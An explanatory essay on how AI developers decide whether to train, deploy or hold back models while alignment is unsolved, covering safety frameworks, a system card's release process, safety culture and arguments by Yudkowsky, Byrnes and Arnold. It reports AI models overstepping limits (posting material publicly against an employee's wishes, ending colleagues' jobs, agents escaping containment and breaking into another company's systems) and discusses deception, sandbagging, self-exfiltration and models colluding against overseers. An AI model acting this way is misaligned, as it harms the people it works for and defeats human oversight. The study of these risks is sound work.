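# Decisions to train, release or hold back AI models while alignment is unsolved

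## Decisions to train, release or hold back an AI model

Frontier developers, also called labs, are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They have to decide whether to start training a model, whether to let their own staff use it and whether to offer it to the public. These go/no-go decisions are often hard because test results are unclear.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in its unreleased model Astra, after testing how well the model could attack computer systems. Critical is the highest level in the company's own rules. For cyberattacks, it means roughly that a model equipped with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had preliminary evidence, but no proof, that Astra might be able to do this, and it had to decide what to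 do with the model despite that uncertainty.

These decisions are difficult partly because test results can be inconclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can show that a model is too weak to have crossed a risk threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has crossed it. A low score shows only the minimum the model can do, since someone with better tools or cleverer instructions may get more out of it later.

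Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably do what its makers intend, a problem that researchers call alignment. Some people conclude that it hardly matters how carefully a developer behaves, since even a careful company lacks the necessary science. Others reply that people still decide whether to start a training run, release a model or stop, and that their habits and priorities influence those decisions. The strength of this reply depends on how often an organization's safety culture has actually changed such a decision, and on whether a lab can hold a model back without technical proof that it is dangerous.

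### From the training run to published weights

The first decision is whether to start a large training run, in which a new model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. There is no model to test yet, so the people who approve the run have only forecasts and the behavior of earlier models to go on. Some developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards or pauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires extra safeguards during development once the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical capability. A developer can stop a run halfway or shelve the result, but it can't recover the money it has spent.

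After that initial stage, developers usually put the model through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward it for results, often while it runs code or uses other tools. An RL run deserves its own decision because the model now takes actions. OpenAI's staff counted their most advanced RL runs among their riskiest work because these can combine a strong model with access to sensitive systems and outside networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the company's newest models and a hold on its largest planned run. Developers also make smaller decisions during a run about whether to continue. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm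 is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, carries risks even though managers can cut off their staff's access at any time. Staff may give the model access to the company's code and servers, and the effects of what it does there can last after that access ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several such cases. An early version was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public website against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

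The developer can next give selected partners access, under terms that limit what they may do with the model, and later open it to everyone. The developer can still withdraw the model as long as it runs on the developer's own computers and customers use it over the internet. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this makes biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for such models, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before any large-scale misuse. The argument works if harm arrives gradually. However, OpenAI tracks these dangers in its framework partly because it expects their worst outcomes to happen suddenly or be irreversible, and withdrawing the model after such an outcome would be too late.

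Of the decisions to go ahead with a model, only publishing its weights is irreversible. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can make its earlier safety reports on a model inapplicable and so require a new review. In that case, it also wants testers to try retraining the model as an attacker would.

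### The possible answers, and who gives them

A developer has several options between going ahead unconditionally and canceling. It can set conditions, such as filters that block requests about weapons. It can stage the release, giving access in steps by model size, user group or feature. Or it can hold the model back until it has better evidence or better safeguards.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes the first recommendation on whether to deploy a model. After reading reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The listed options do not include canceling. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favors conditional approval.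 OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the final decision on risk and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. The two officials need advance approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger to what other companies' models already pose.

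Governments can impose decisions about training and release on companies, and they also influence the decisions companies make themselves. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits to report certain incidents to the authorities and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though the company's staff still decide what level is acceptable. The legal definitions cover smaller harms than OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* does. They include risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

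### The procedure for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic includes a section on its release decision in every system card, the long technical report that accompanies a model. The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview is unusually detailed, and is interesting mainly for a decision made well before release.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be much stronger than its predecessors. Until then, Anthropic had let employees use a new snapshot, a version saved partway through training, as soon as its results on tests run during training looked good enough. This time, managers kept the model out of agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer by itself, for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers. Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams, the last of which studies models' inner workings, ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed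 a week of real requests from Anthropic's own coding tools, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tested whether it would steal its own weights under pressure. The staff combined their findings into a single recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and the model went into internal use on February 24.

The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They missed the behavior that later worried Anthropic most, which emerged only in monitored everyday use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents there, nearly all with early versions. In its own review, Anthropic gives several reasons the testers missed this behavior. The automated tester could not easily simulate the very long working sessions in which it arose, and the worst acts were so rare that finding them took a large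 number of sessions. A small test group also could not reproduce the variety of real work, and the 24-hour limit led them to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally. It still thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with more tests inside real tools.

Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk in a separate process. Specialists wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but acknowledged how much this conclusion depended on judgment. The model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely on softer evidence such as trend lines and reports from employees. Anthropic also concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research,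 but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

Anthropic then released the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to a footnote in the card, the RSP did not require this restriction, so Anthropic's leaders could have chosen to sell the model.

### Misuse, misalignment and safety culture

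OpenAI defines alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. Misalignment is a system's failure to do so, and the harm comes from the goals the system itself pursues, whereas misuse is harm done by people who use the system. Holding back a model prevents much misuse because most would-be attackers never get access. It protects much less against a misaligned model, which can already act during reinforcement learning or on the company's own servers.

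Misuse and misalignment also require different evidence. To argue that misuse is under control, OpenAI's staff can point to a model that refuses harmful requests, monitoring that catches abusers, or customers they have reason to trust. For misalignment, they would have to show, for example, that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, that it follows instructions reliably even in unfamiliar situations, or that oversight or restricted permissions would stop the harm. Claims about the model's reliability are hard to support while alignment is unsolved.

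The clearest definition of safety culture comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a shared vocabulary with the industry and published it in 2014 as *Safety Culture Common Language*. It defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviors that result when leaders and individuals commit together "to emphasize safety over competing goals" in order to protect people and the environment. The competing goals are production, schedule and cost. In 2002, investigators had traced damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio partly to weaknesses in safety culture, and the NRC changed its inspections to detect such weaknesses earlier.

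The NRC describes safety culture in fairly concrete terms. Workers stop when conditions are uncertain, and they investigate an odd reading before they blame the instrument. Managers support people who halt work for safety reasons, and whoever proposes an action has to show that it is safe to proceed. People can do all this without having solved the underlying physics, but they must sometimes give up something important for safety. A lab where everyone talks about safety and nobody has ever given anything up for it therefore offers little evidence of a safety culture in this sense.

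### Written rules and the people who apply them

A company's safety framework may not reflect its culture, because people have to interpret the rules and sometimes waive or rewrite them.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. When Astra was suspected of having reached that level, OpenAI stopped a good deal of work but continued some Astra training under its strictest security controls. Whether this met the requirement depends on whether a model that may be Critical counts as Critical, and on what it takes to have "specified" a safeguard. OpenAI's own staff decide both questions. They have leaned toward caution on the first. The company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, and describes this as "an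 abundance of caution".

Lapses in following a safety policy are usually mundane. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. According to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), the company judged the added risk minimal and decided that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules. The new version extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic says the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but the change could also be seen as relaxing a deadline because the company had missed it. An outsider would have trouble telling which explanation is right.

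Developers have loosened their safety commitments most by rewriting them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even while it proceeds. OpenAI also loosened a rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once said it would release no model above "medium risk". Under its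 2025 framework, it may release models with High capability once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

That framework also contained a forecast, namely that OpenAI would update it before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the update was still under way, with models approaching or reaching that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (The title refers to a recent security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

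Rewriting a safety policy does not necessarily mean that a company's safety culture has decayed. Rules written in 2023 for models that did not exist yet were bound to need correction, and some of Anthropic's later changes tightened oversight, for example by letting the trust demand an outside review. But much depends on the few people who control the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to it, interprets it and approves decisions under it. The board must approve the changes, and employees can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

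A company's compliance with a rule is weak evidence about its culture, because the rule may be lenient or recently rewritten. Decisions that the rule did not require are better evidence. Holding Mythos Preview back from general sale suggests a cautious culture, while granting a waiver to meet a launch date would suggest the opposite. But a company might also limit a model to a few partners because it is short of computing capacity or because scarcity is good publicity.

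## The view that the danger lies in missing science

Some of the people most worried about AI argue that a lab's culture makes very little difference, because the best-run company knows no more about alignment than the worst-run.

People who hold this view argue that engineers who build something that has to work the first time need a specification of what it should do, a model of how it works, and tests that match the conditions of use. They say that nobody has any of these for highly capable AI, and that careful procedure cannot replace them. They conclude that a well-run lab that builds such a system will fail just as a careless one would.

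### Engineering without a second try

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and former physicist, describes the engineering side of the argument in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a capable person can.) He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had accused people worried about extinction of foolishly rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted AI developers to write specifications hundreds of pages long that set out the required behaviors and acceptable error rates for each use.

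Byrnes spent 2015 to 2021 at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design work on other projects and says he isn't really an expert, but he saw how these colleagues worked.

The engineers began with a specification. A sensor, for instance, had to measure a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits. They also listed the conditions it would face, including temperature, vibration and deliberate interference. They then built models that predicted the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its parts. The models covered how likely each part was to fail and what would follow, so the engineers could work out where they needed backups, safety margins or regular inspections.

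Next the engineers compared the models with detailed simulations and laboratory tests. On a space project, they might shake a device, spin it in a centrifuge, put it in a vacuum, irradiate it, and heat and cool it. They wanted many measurements, not just a pass, because any mismatch with their predictions would point to something they had left out. They inspected the device at every stage of construction. For software, they checked that the code met the specification and that the specification met the real need. According to Byrnes, all this depends on competent people who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and on an organization that studies its faults and near misses.

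Even then, engineers normally don't rely on a device until it has passed a realistic full-scale test. The solar-probe team could not run one because they could not reproduce the corona on Earth. They could test the sensor against heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it entered the corona, and it did. Byrnes thinks such success requires understanding a device deeply enough to predict how it will behave in conditions that could not be tested.

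### Why AI developers cannot yet do the same

Byrnes thinks AI developers get stuck when they try to specify what an AI should do. Suppose someone wanted an AGI to found a company, run it by itself and earn a fortune like Jeff Bezos's. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. Such an AGI would be valuable because it did things its makers had not imagined, and it would do them too fast for people to check.

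Byrnes rejects the objection that developers need only specify what the system must not do, such as break the law, arguing that a capable system told to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If developers could get it to obey the spirit of the rules, the list would need only one entry, "Don't do bad things". Nobody knows how to reliably build a system that obeys either the letter or the spirit of such rules.

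One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that developers already write very long specifications for their chatbots, covering what to do when a user asks for a bioweapon or for medical advice. This is a fair point about today's products, but such a document only describes the behavior a developer wants. The solar-probe engineers could also work out from the sensor's parts whether it would meet its specification, whereas nobody can work out from a model's weights whether the model will meet its own.

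Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, stressed this point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. Developers train a model by rewarding behavior they can observe. Yudkowsky argues that this gives them no general way to put a particular aim into the model or to verify that it is there. A model with different aims might behave well during training to mislead its developers.

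He also argues that developers can't let a model try to kill people and then correct it, so they have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behavior continues when it is stronger. Some problems may not appear until then. For example, a model has no real opportunity to overpower its developers until it is strong enough to succeed. Yudkowsky calls this moment the "first critical try", since a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make another attempt.

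He thinks alignment is possible. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. In his view, people today lack the time and the repeated attempts that scientists usually get.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI development to alchemy. Alchemists might discover a few rules of thumb, but they had no chemistry to predict what would happen in a new case. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok made antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that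 nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. It is mixed evidence for the science-first view because, although xAI evidently could not predict what its instruction would do, more careful testing might have caught the problem before users did.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can rely on AI to solve alignment. They argue that a system able to solve the problem would be clever enough to deceive people, who have no reliable way to tell a correct solution from a flawed one.

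Some policy researchers hold a milder version of the view. Janků, Reddel and colleagues described safe AI as an unsolved scientific problem in *We have no science of safe AI*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models. They found that the usual safety techniques often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, so it can still be exploited. They proposed that governments fund the missing science, because they thought companies were unlikely to prioritize it.

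### How far alignment was from solved in 2026

By early 2026 several researchers thought alignment was turning out easier than Yudkowsky had expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment.

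One reason for this optimism is that language models learn from human writing. Earlier systems learned by trial and error, for example by playing millions of games against themselves, and researchers did not know how to teach them human values. Today's models pick up some understanding of those values from the text, though a model can understand what people want without pursuing it.

The other reason, which bears more directly on the science-first argument, is that developers may be able to correct their mistakes as models improve. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that models improve gradually and developers can improve their safeguards along with them. Garriga-Alonso expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are so expensive and progress has been so smooth. Developers could then fail at alignment many times and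 learn from each failure. Researchers also set up simplified situations in which real models misbehave, to measure which remedies work.

Byrnes replies that gradual progress does not make the last step safe. If you fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a space probe in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its aging battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers could fix software faults only while the lander could still receive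 updates.

The two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest. The researcher Paul Christiano, in earlier replies to Yudkowsky quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, expected to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks thought AI systems might attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch it. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied any of this, and that the issue is whether developers will learn enough. Another commenter said the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker models will still hold for much stronger ones. This seems right, and stories about Mars probes don't provide a way to estimate that amount.

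The optimists also think this science is missing. Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was pleased with early methods for using AI to supervise AI, but expected many of them to fail once models far exceeded human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

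Developers have built much stronger models since then, including Mythos Preview and Astra, and their safeguards have not always kept up. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that by late August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The developers could still investigate and respond, as Leike's argument requires, but they also rely partly on containment to keep failures small while they learn.

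### Whether careful procedure can replace understanding

Yudkowsky's best evidence against relying on care is another NASA mission, the $813 million Mars Observer. It went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA lost the probe despite having experienced staff, extensive tests and an excellent grasp of the physics.

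This shows that care and good science together can fail, but not that care achieves nothing when the science is poor. Yudkowsky supports the second claim with a hypothetical example. He says no amount of professionalism would have enabled the NASA of the 1970s to make a virus that stops people aging, or even to come close.

Critics reply that people often get dependable results from things they don't fully understand. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that if 99.9% of the copies of an AI behaved well, developers could have them check the rest, much as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This works best when the parts fail independently. Copies of one model share weights and so may share a flaw, and Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to cooperate against their overseers.

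*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares alignment to creating an army that won't stage a coup. Many governments have managed this without a theory of soldiers' minds. The critic is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. However, an army that obeys on exercises may still rebel in a crisis, and Byrnes worries about the same gap between test and use. He compares it to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. That record tells you little about how the car will do at high speed in cold rain.

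Careful procedure, such as monitoring models and heeding the results, also produces some of the missing knowledge. Anthropic found the worst behavior of early versions of Mythos Preview by monitoring everyday use, after its 24-hour check had missed it.

Knowledge is also of little use to an organization that won't act on it. Yudkowsky notes that the designers of the Chernobyl reactor at least had a written theory of why it would not explode, which is more than he thinks AI companies have. A reader replied in the comments that at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a reactor of that type could explode under the same conditions in which one later did. According to the reader, the authorities considered the fix too expensive and had the manuals forbid operators from approaching those conditions, but the control system did not display the value operators needed to watch.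 The reader cites no documents, but if the account is right, the scientific warning existed and the failure lay with the organization.

The claim that procedure cannot replace understanding is therefore most convincing for systems so capable that one failure would be irreversible, because monitoring and studying near misses would come too late. These habits are useful with weaker systems, but a careful lab also has to judge when its systems are approaching the dangerous level. Yudkowsky himself writes that serious people have some sense of how hard a project is and don't attempt just anything when the stakes are high. A careful organization might sometimes conclude that it should not build a system at all.

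### "Not enough" and "no difference"

The argument gives good support to the weak conclusion that culture is not enough. No lab, however good its habits, can yet build a system far more capable than people and have strong grounds to trust it. Yudkowsky came close to the strong conclusion, that culture makes no difference, in remarks to the New York Times reported in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. He called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the field and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, then added, "None of this makes a difference". He was arguing that the law should treat all the companies alike.

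The engineering argument concerns what happens when a lab builds and runs a dangerous system, but a lab's culture might lead it not to. The strong conclusion, that such a culture would change nothing, therefore does not follow from missing science alone. It also requires the assumption that somebody else will build the system anyway.

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a questioner asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He answered "Technical difficulties", but explained that even a few well-coordinated projects could not stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years later. He calls the problem technical because he thinks the way out is to align an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else. In *AGI Ruin* he similarly imagines Google DeepMind discovering that a model is planning to kill people and refusing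 to run it, and Facebook's lab destroying the world two years later. Yet he also names the shortage of time as one of the things that make alignment so hard, so two more years would be worth something to researchers, even if he considers that far too little.

Others who take the danger seriously think effort matters a lot. Greenblatt calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and won't do so without regulation. If either is right, an organization's priorities affect how quickly researchers develop the missing science.

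Byrnes, too, criticizes the companies as well as the science. He writes that even if someone worked out how to apply high-reliability engineering to AGI, the companies seem to lack the capability, the culture, the time and for the most part even the desire to do it. He refers readers to the requirements for an AGI project in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which Yudkowsky had drafted five years before publication. MIRI summarized these requirements in a 2017 strategy text, and they suggest that a project's culture matters. They included tight security, secrecy about research, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, heavy priority for alignment work, and a big enough lead over rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI also asked for a thorough understanding of the AI system, and believed that no existing project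 met all the organizational conditions.

For now, both writers' arguments favor leaving the most dangerous systems unbuilt. Byrnes describes the engineering practices as the bare minimum for turning a hopeless task into a very difficult one, and nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. A lab that accepts this has a strong reason to hold back. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) calls for a global treaty to restrict the specialized hardware used to train and run frontier models. Governments would then be making the no-go decision for every developer at once. Yudkowsky does not think one company could achieve this by stopping alone, because the others would carry on.

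## The view that restraint matters most when the science is missing

People who think a lab's culture matters point out that somebody still has to decide whether to build a system that nobody knows how to make safe. When test results are inconclusive, one lab may go ahead because nothing has proved the system dangerous, while another with the same results may wait for proof that it is safe.

These labs differ in how much doubt they will tolerate. That tolerance depends on law and money, but also on culture: whether managers want to hear bad news, whether they reward or sideline an engineer who raises an alarm, and whether anyone at the company has seen a project stop for safety reasons. Culture would matter less if the science were better. With a test that reliably separated safe models from dangerous ones, careful and careless labs would more often reach the same decision.

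### A rule for holding or going ahead

A rough calculation helps to show where labs can differ. Suppose a lab is thinking of holding a model back for a few months. Let p be the chance that the model has a catastrophic flaw, L the loss if it does, and r the share of the risk that the delay would remove. The lab should hold the model if

r × p × L > the cost of the delay.

Suppose the lab puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, the loss from it at $1,000 billion and the cost of a delay at $5 billion. If the delay would remove half the risk, it would save $10 billion on average (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000), and the lab should hold the model back. If it would remove only a tenth, it would save $2 billion, and the lab should go ahead.

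A rival lab with an identical model might put the chance of a flaw at 0.5%. A delay that halves the risk would then save only $2.5 billion in expected harm, so the lab releases the model. The delay breaks even at a 1% chance, and no existing test can distinguish a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a 2% chance.

The labs could agree about the evidence and still make different decisions. If both put the chance between 0.5% and 2%, a lab that acts on the 2% figure will hold back while one that acts on 0.5% will go ahead. OpenAI leaned toward the more cautious approach when it treated models as over a risk threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

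Published estimates of p differ far more than this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, lists several. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% for the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed. The forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%. These figures don't all describe the same event, but that explains only part of the gap.

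Individual experts also change their minds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, cut one estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%, though it covered only the danger that training a model purely to predict text would produce something with aims of its own. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) thinks models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by as much as the higher stakes require. On his view, p in the inequality is falling but L is growing faster.

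L also depends on whose losses the lab counts. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a lab that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller figure than one that counted everyone's. Counting future generations can change the answer completely. About two decades ago, the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point might be worth a delay of over 10 million years, according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counted only people alive today, many of whom would die waiting for medicine that a superintelligence might invent. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if the launch went well. On those assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%.

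Someone at the lab has to choose which of these figures to use in the inequality, usually under pressure to release the model, and the lab's culture influences that choice.

### Arnold's condition for climbing step by step

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, looked at what this means for the labs' plans in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023). Bootstrapping here means using each generation of AI to help align the next. The lab builds a weak system, uses it to work out how to control a slightly stronger one, has other AIs watch for suspicious behavior, and repeats.

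Most of the debate had been about whether the techniques would work. Arnold was more interested in a step that planners usually left unstated. Before each increase in power, the people in charge have to ask whether the next system is safe to run. He wrote that pausing the project indefinitely must be "a real, live possibility" every time. A pause with no restart date is much harder on an organization than a two-week pause like the one OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Arnold thinks that without that readiness to stop, the plan amounts to building AGI and causing a catastrophe.

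He lists several reasons why labs would find it hard to stop. Somebody has to notice that it is time to stop, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon major plans. The signs may also be subtle. OpenAI missed one problem in its training for months, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026).

During a pause, a manager also has to decide what everyone else should do. Arnold, who had been a manager, found it hard to think while people sat around waiting for instructions. Telling them to do nothing is demoralizing. If they are told to find something useful to do, they may carry on making the AI more capable without supervision. Giving them proper assignments takes up attention that the manager needs for the dangerous system.

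Even if the managers have a plan for these employees, it doesn't help much unless the employees know about it. Otherwise they may worry about layoffs and make the subject unpleasant to raise. Arnold had seen managers put off decisions they knew were right because the conversations were so tense.

Researchers who disagree with a pause can also quit and do the same work somewhere less careful. Arnold therefore wants everyone with real influence, including engineers with no formal authority, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties.

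This is why he calls it more a problem of culture than of process. People who don't believe in the danger will follow the letter of a safety procedure and work around its purpose, and some procedures are just for show, which makes the useful ones harder to defend. He thinks a lab has to make this one of its top three priorities, but the lab staff he talked to seemed to have it in their top seven.

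Arnold admits he can't really prove this. His view comes from about ten years of trying to change how groups behave. He also cites a group of hospitals in Iowa that reported a large fall in serious safety events after eight years of work on management and culture. He isn't sure he believes the hospitals' numbers, but he argues that if change takes that long in a field where mistakes show up quickly and nobody wants to kill a patient, AI labs should have started early. He heard a less encouraging account of biology laboratories from a former lab worker, who told him that staff generally do as little for safety as they can get away with and that their leaders argue for the lowest safety category they can justify.

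Some of Arnold's readers preferred remedies that depend less on everyone having the right attitude. One suggested stop-work authority, a rule in some industries that lets any employee halt work that seems unsafe. Arnold called this his dream but thought labs were several steps away from it. Another reader, who had worked on chips and self-driving cars, described companies where a separate team, often bigger than the design team, only looks for faults. Senior managers then review the evidence and decide whether to launch, wait or launch a reduced version. A third reader thought that only outside regulation creates such cultures, and predicted that most companies with strong risk management would turn out to answer to a regulator.

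That prediction is plausible, since the nuclear plants and banks people cite as examples do have regulators. But it is about where a culture of restraint comes from, and such a culture could still change a lab's decisions.

Arnold spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weren't putting more emphasis on reliability. In a later note on *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, he wrote that the effort had petered out. He was also undecided about whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would constrain the company in practice. Anthropic has since dropped the part of the policy closest to what he had asked for, a commitment to hold back regardless of what its rivals did.

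### What an approval is worth

Arnold also refers to Scott Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* (2019), a short post made up of nine little stories, none about AI. In one, Frank has a job or relationship that depends on his believing something. He honestly tries to find out whether it is true and mostly decides that it is, but he still suspects that he couldn't have decided otherwise. A safety reviewer whose employer has already announced a launch date is in much the same position.

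Garrabrant's last story gives the mathematical principle of conservation of expected evidence. If one answer would make you more confident, the opposite answer must be possible and must make you less confident.

Suppose that 2% of the models a lab submits for review have a catastrophic flaw. If the reviewers approve everything, an approved model still has a 2% chance of being flawed. Now suppose they block 80% of the flawed models and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. The chance of a flaw falls to about 0.45% in an approved model and rises to about 14% in a blocked one. With a break-even point of 1%, as in the earlier example, the lab should release the models the reviewers approve and hold the ones they block. It will sometimes pay $5 billion to delay a sound model, but the reviewers could rule out that mistake only by approving every model, including the flawed ones.

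Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about safety tests. In one version of his model, researchers run a new test each time they cut a system's risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This works better than any launch date fixed in advance. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

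Garrabrant's point is harder for outsiders to apply, because a lab that has approved every model may have reviewers who can't refuse, or may never have built a model that deserved refusal.

### Failing at an easy problem

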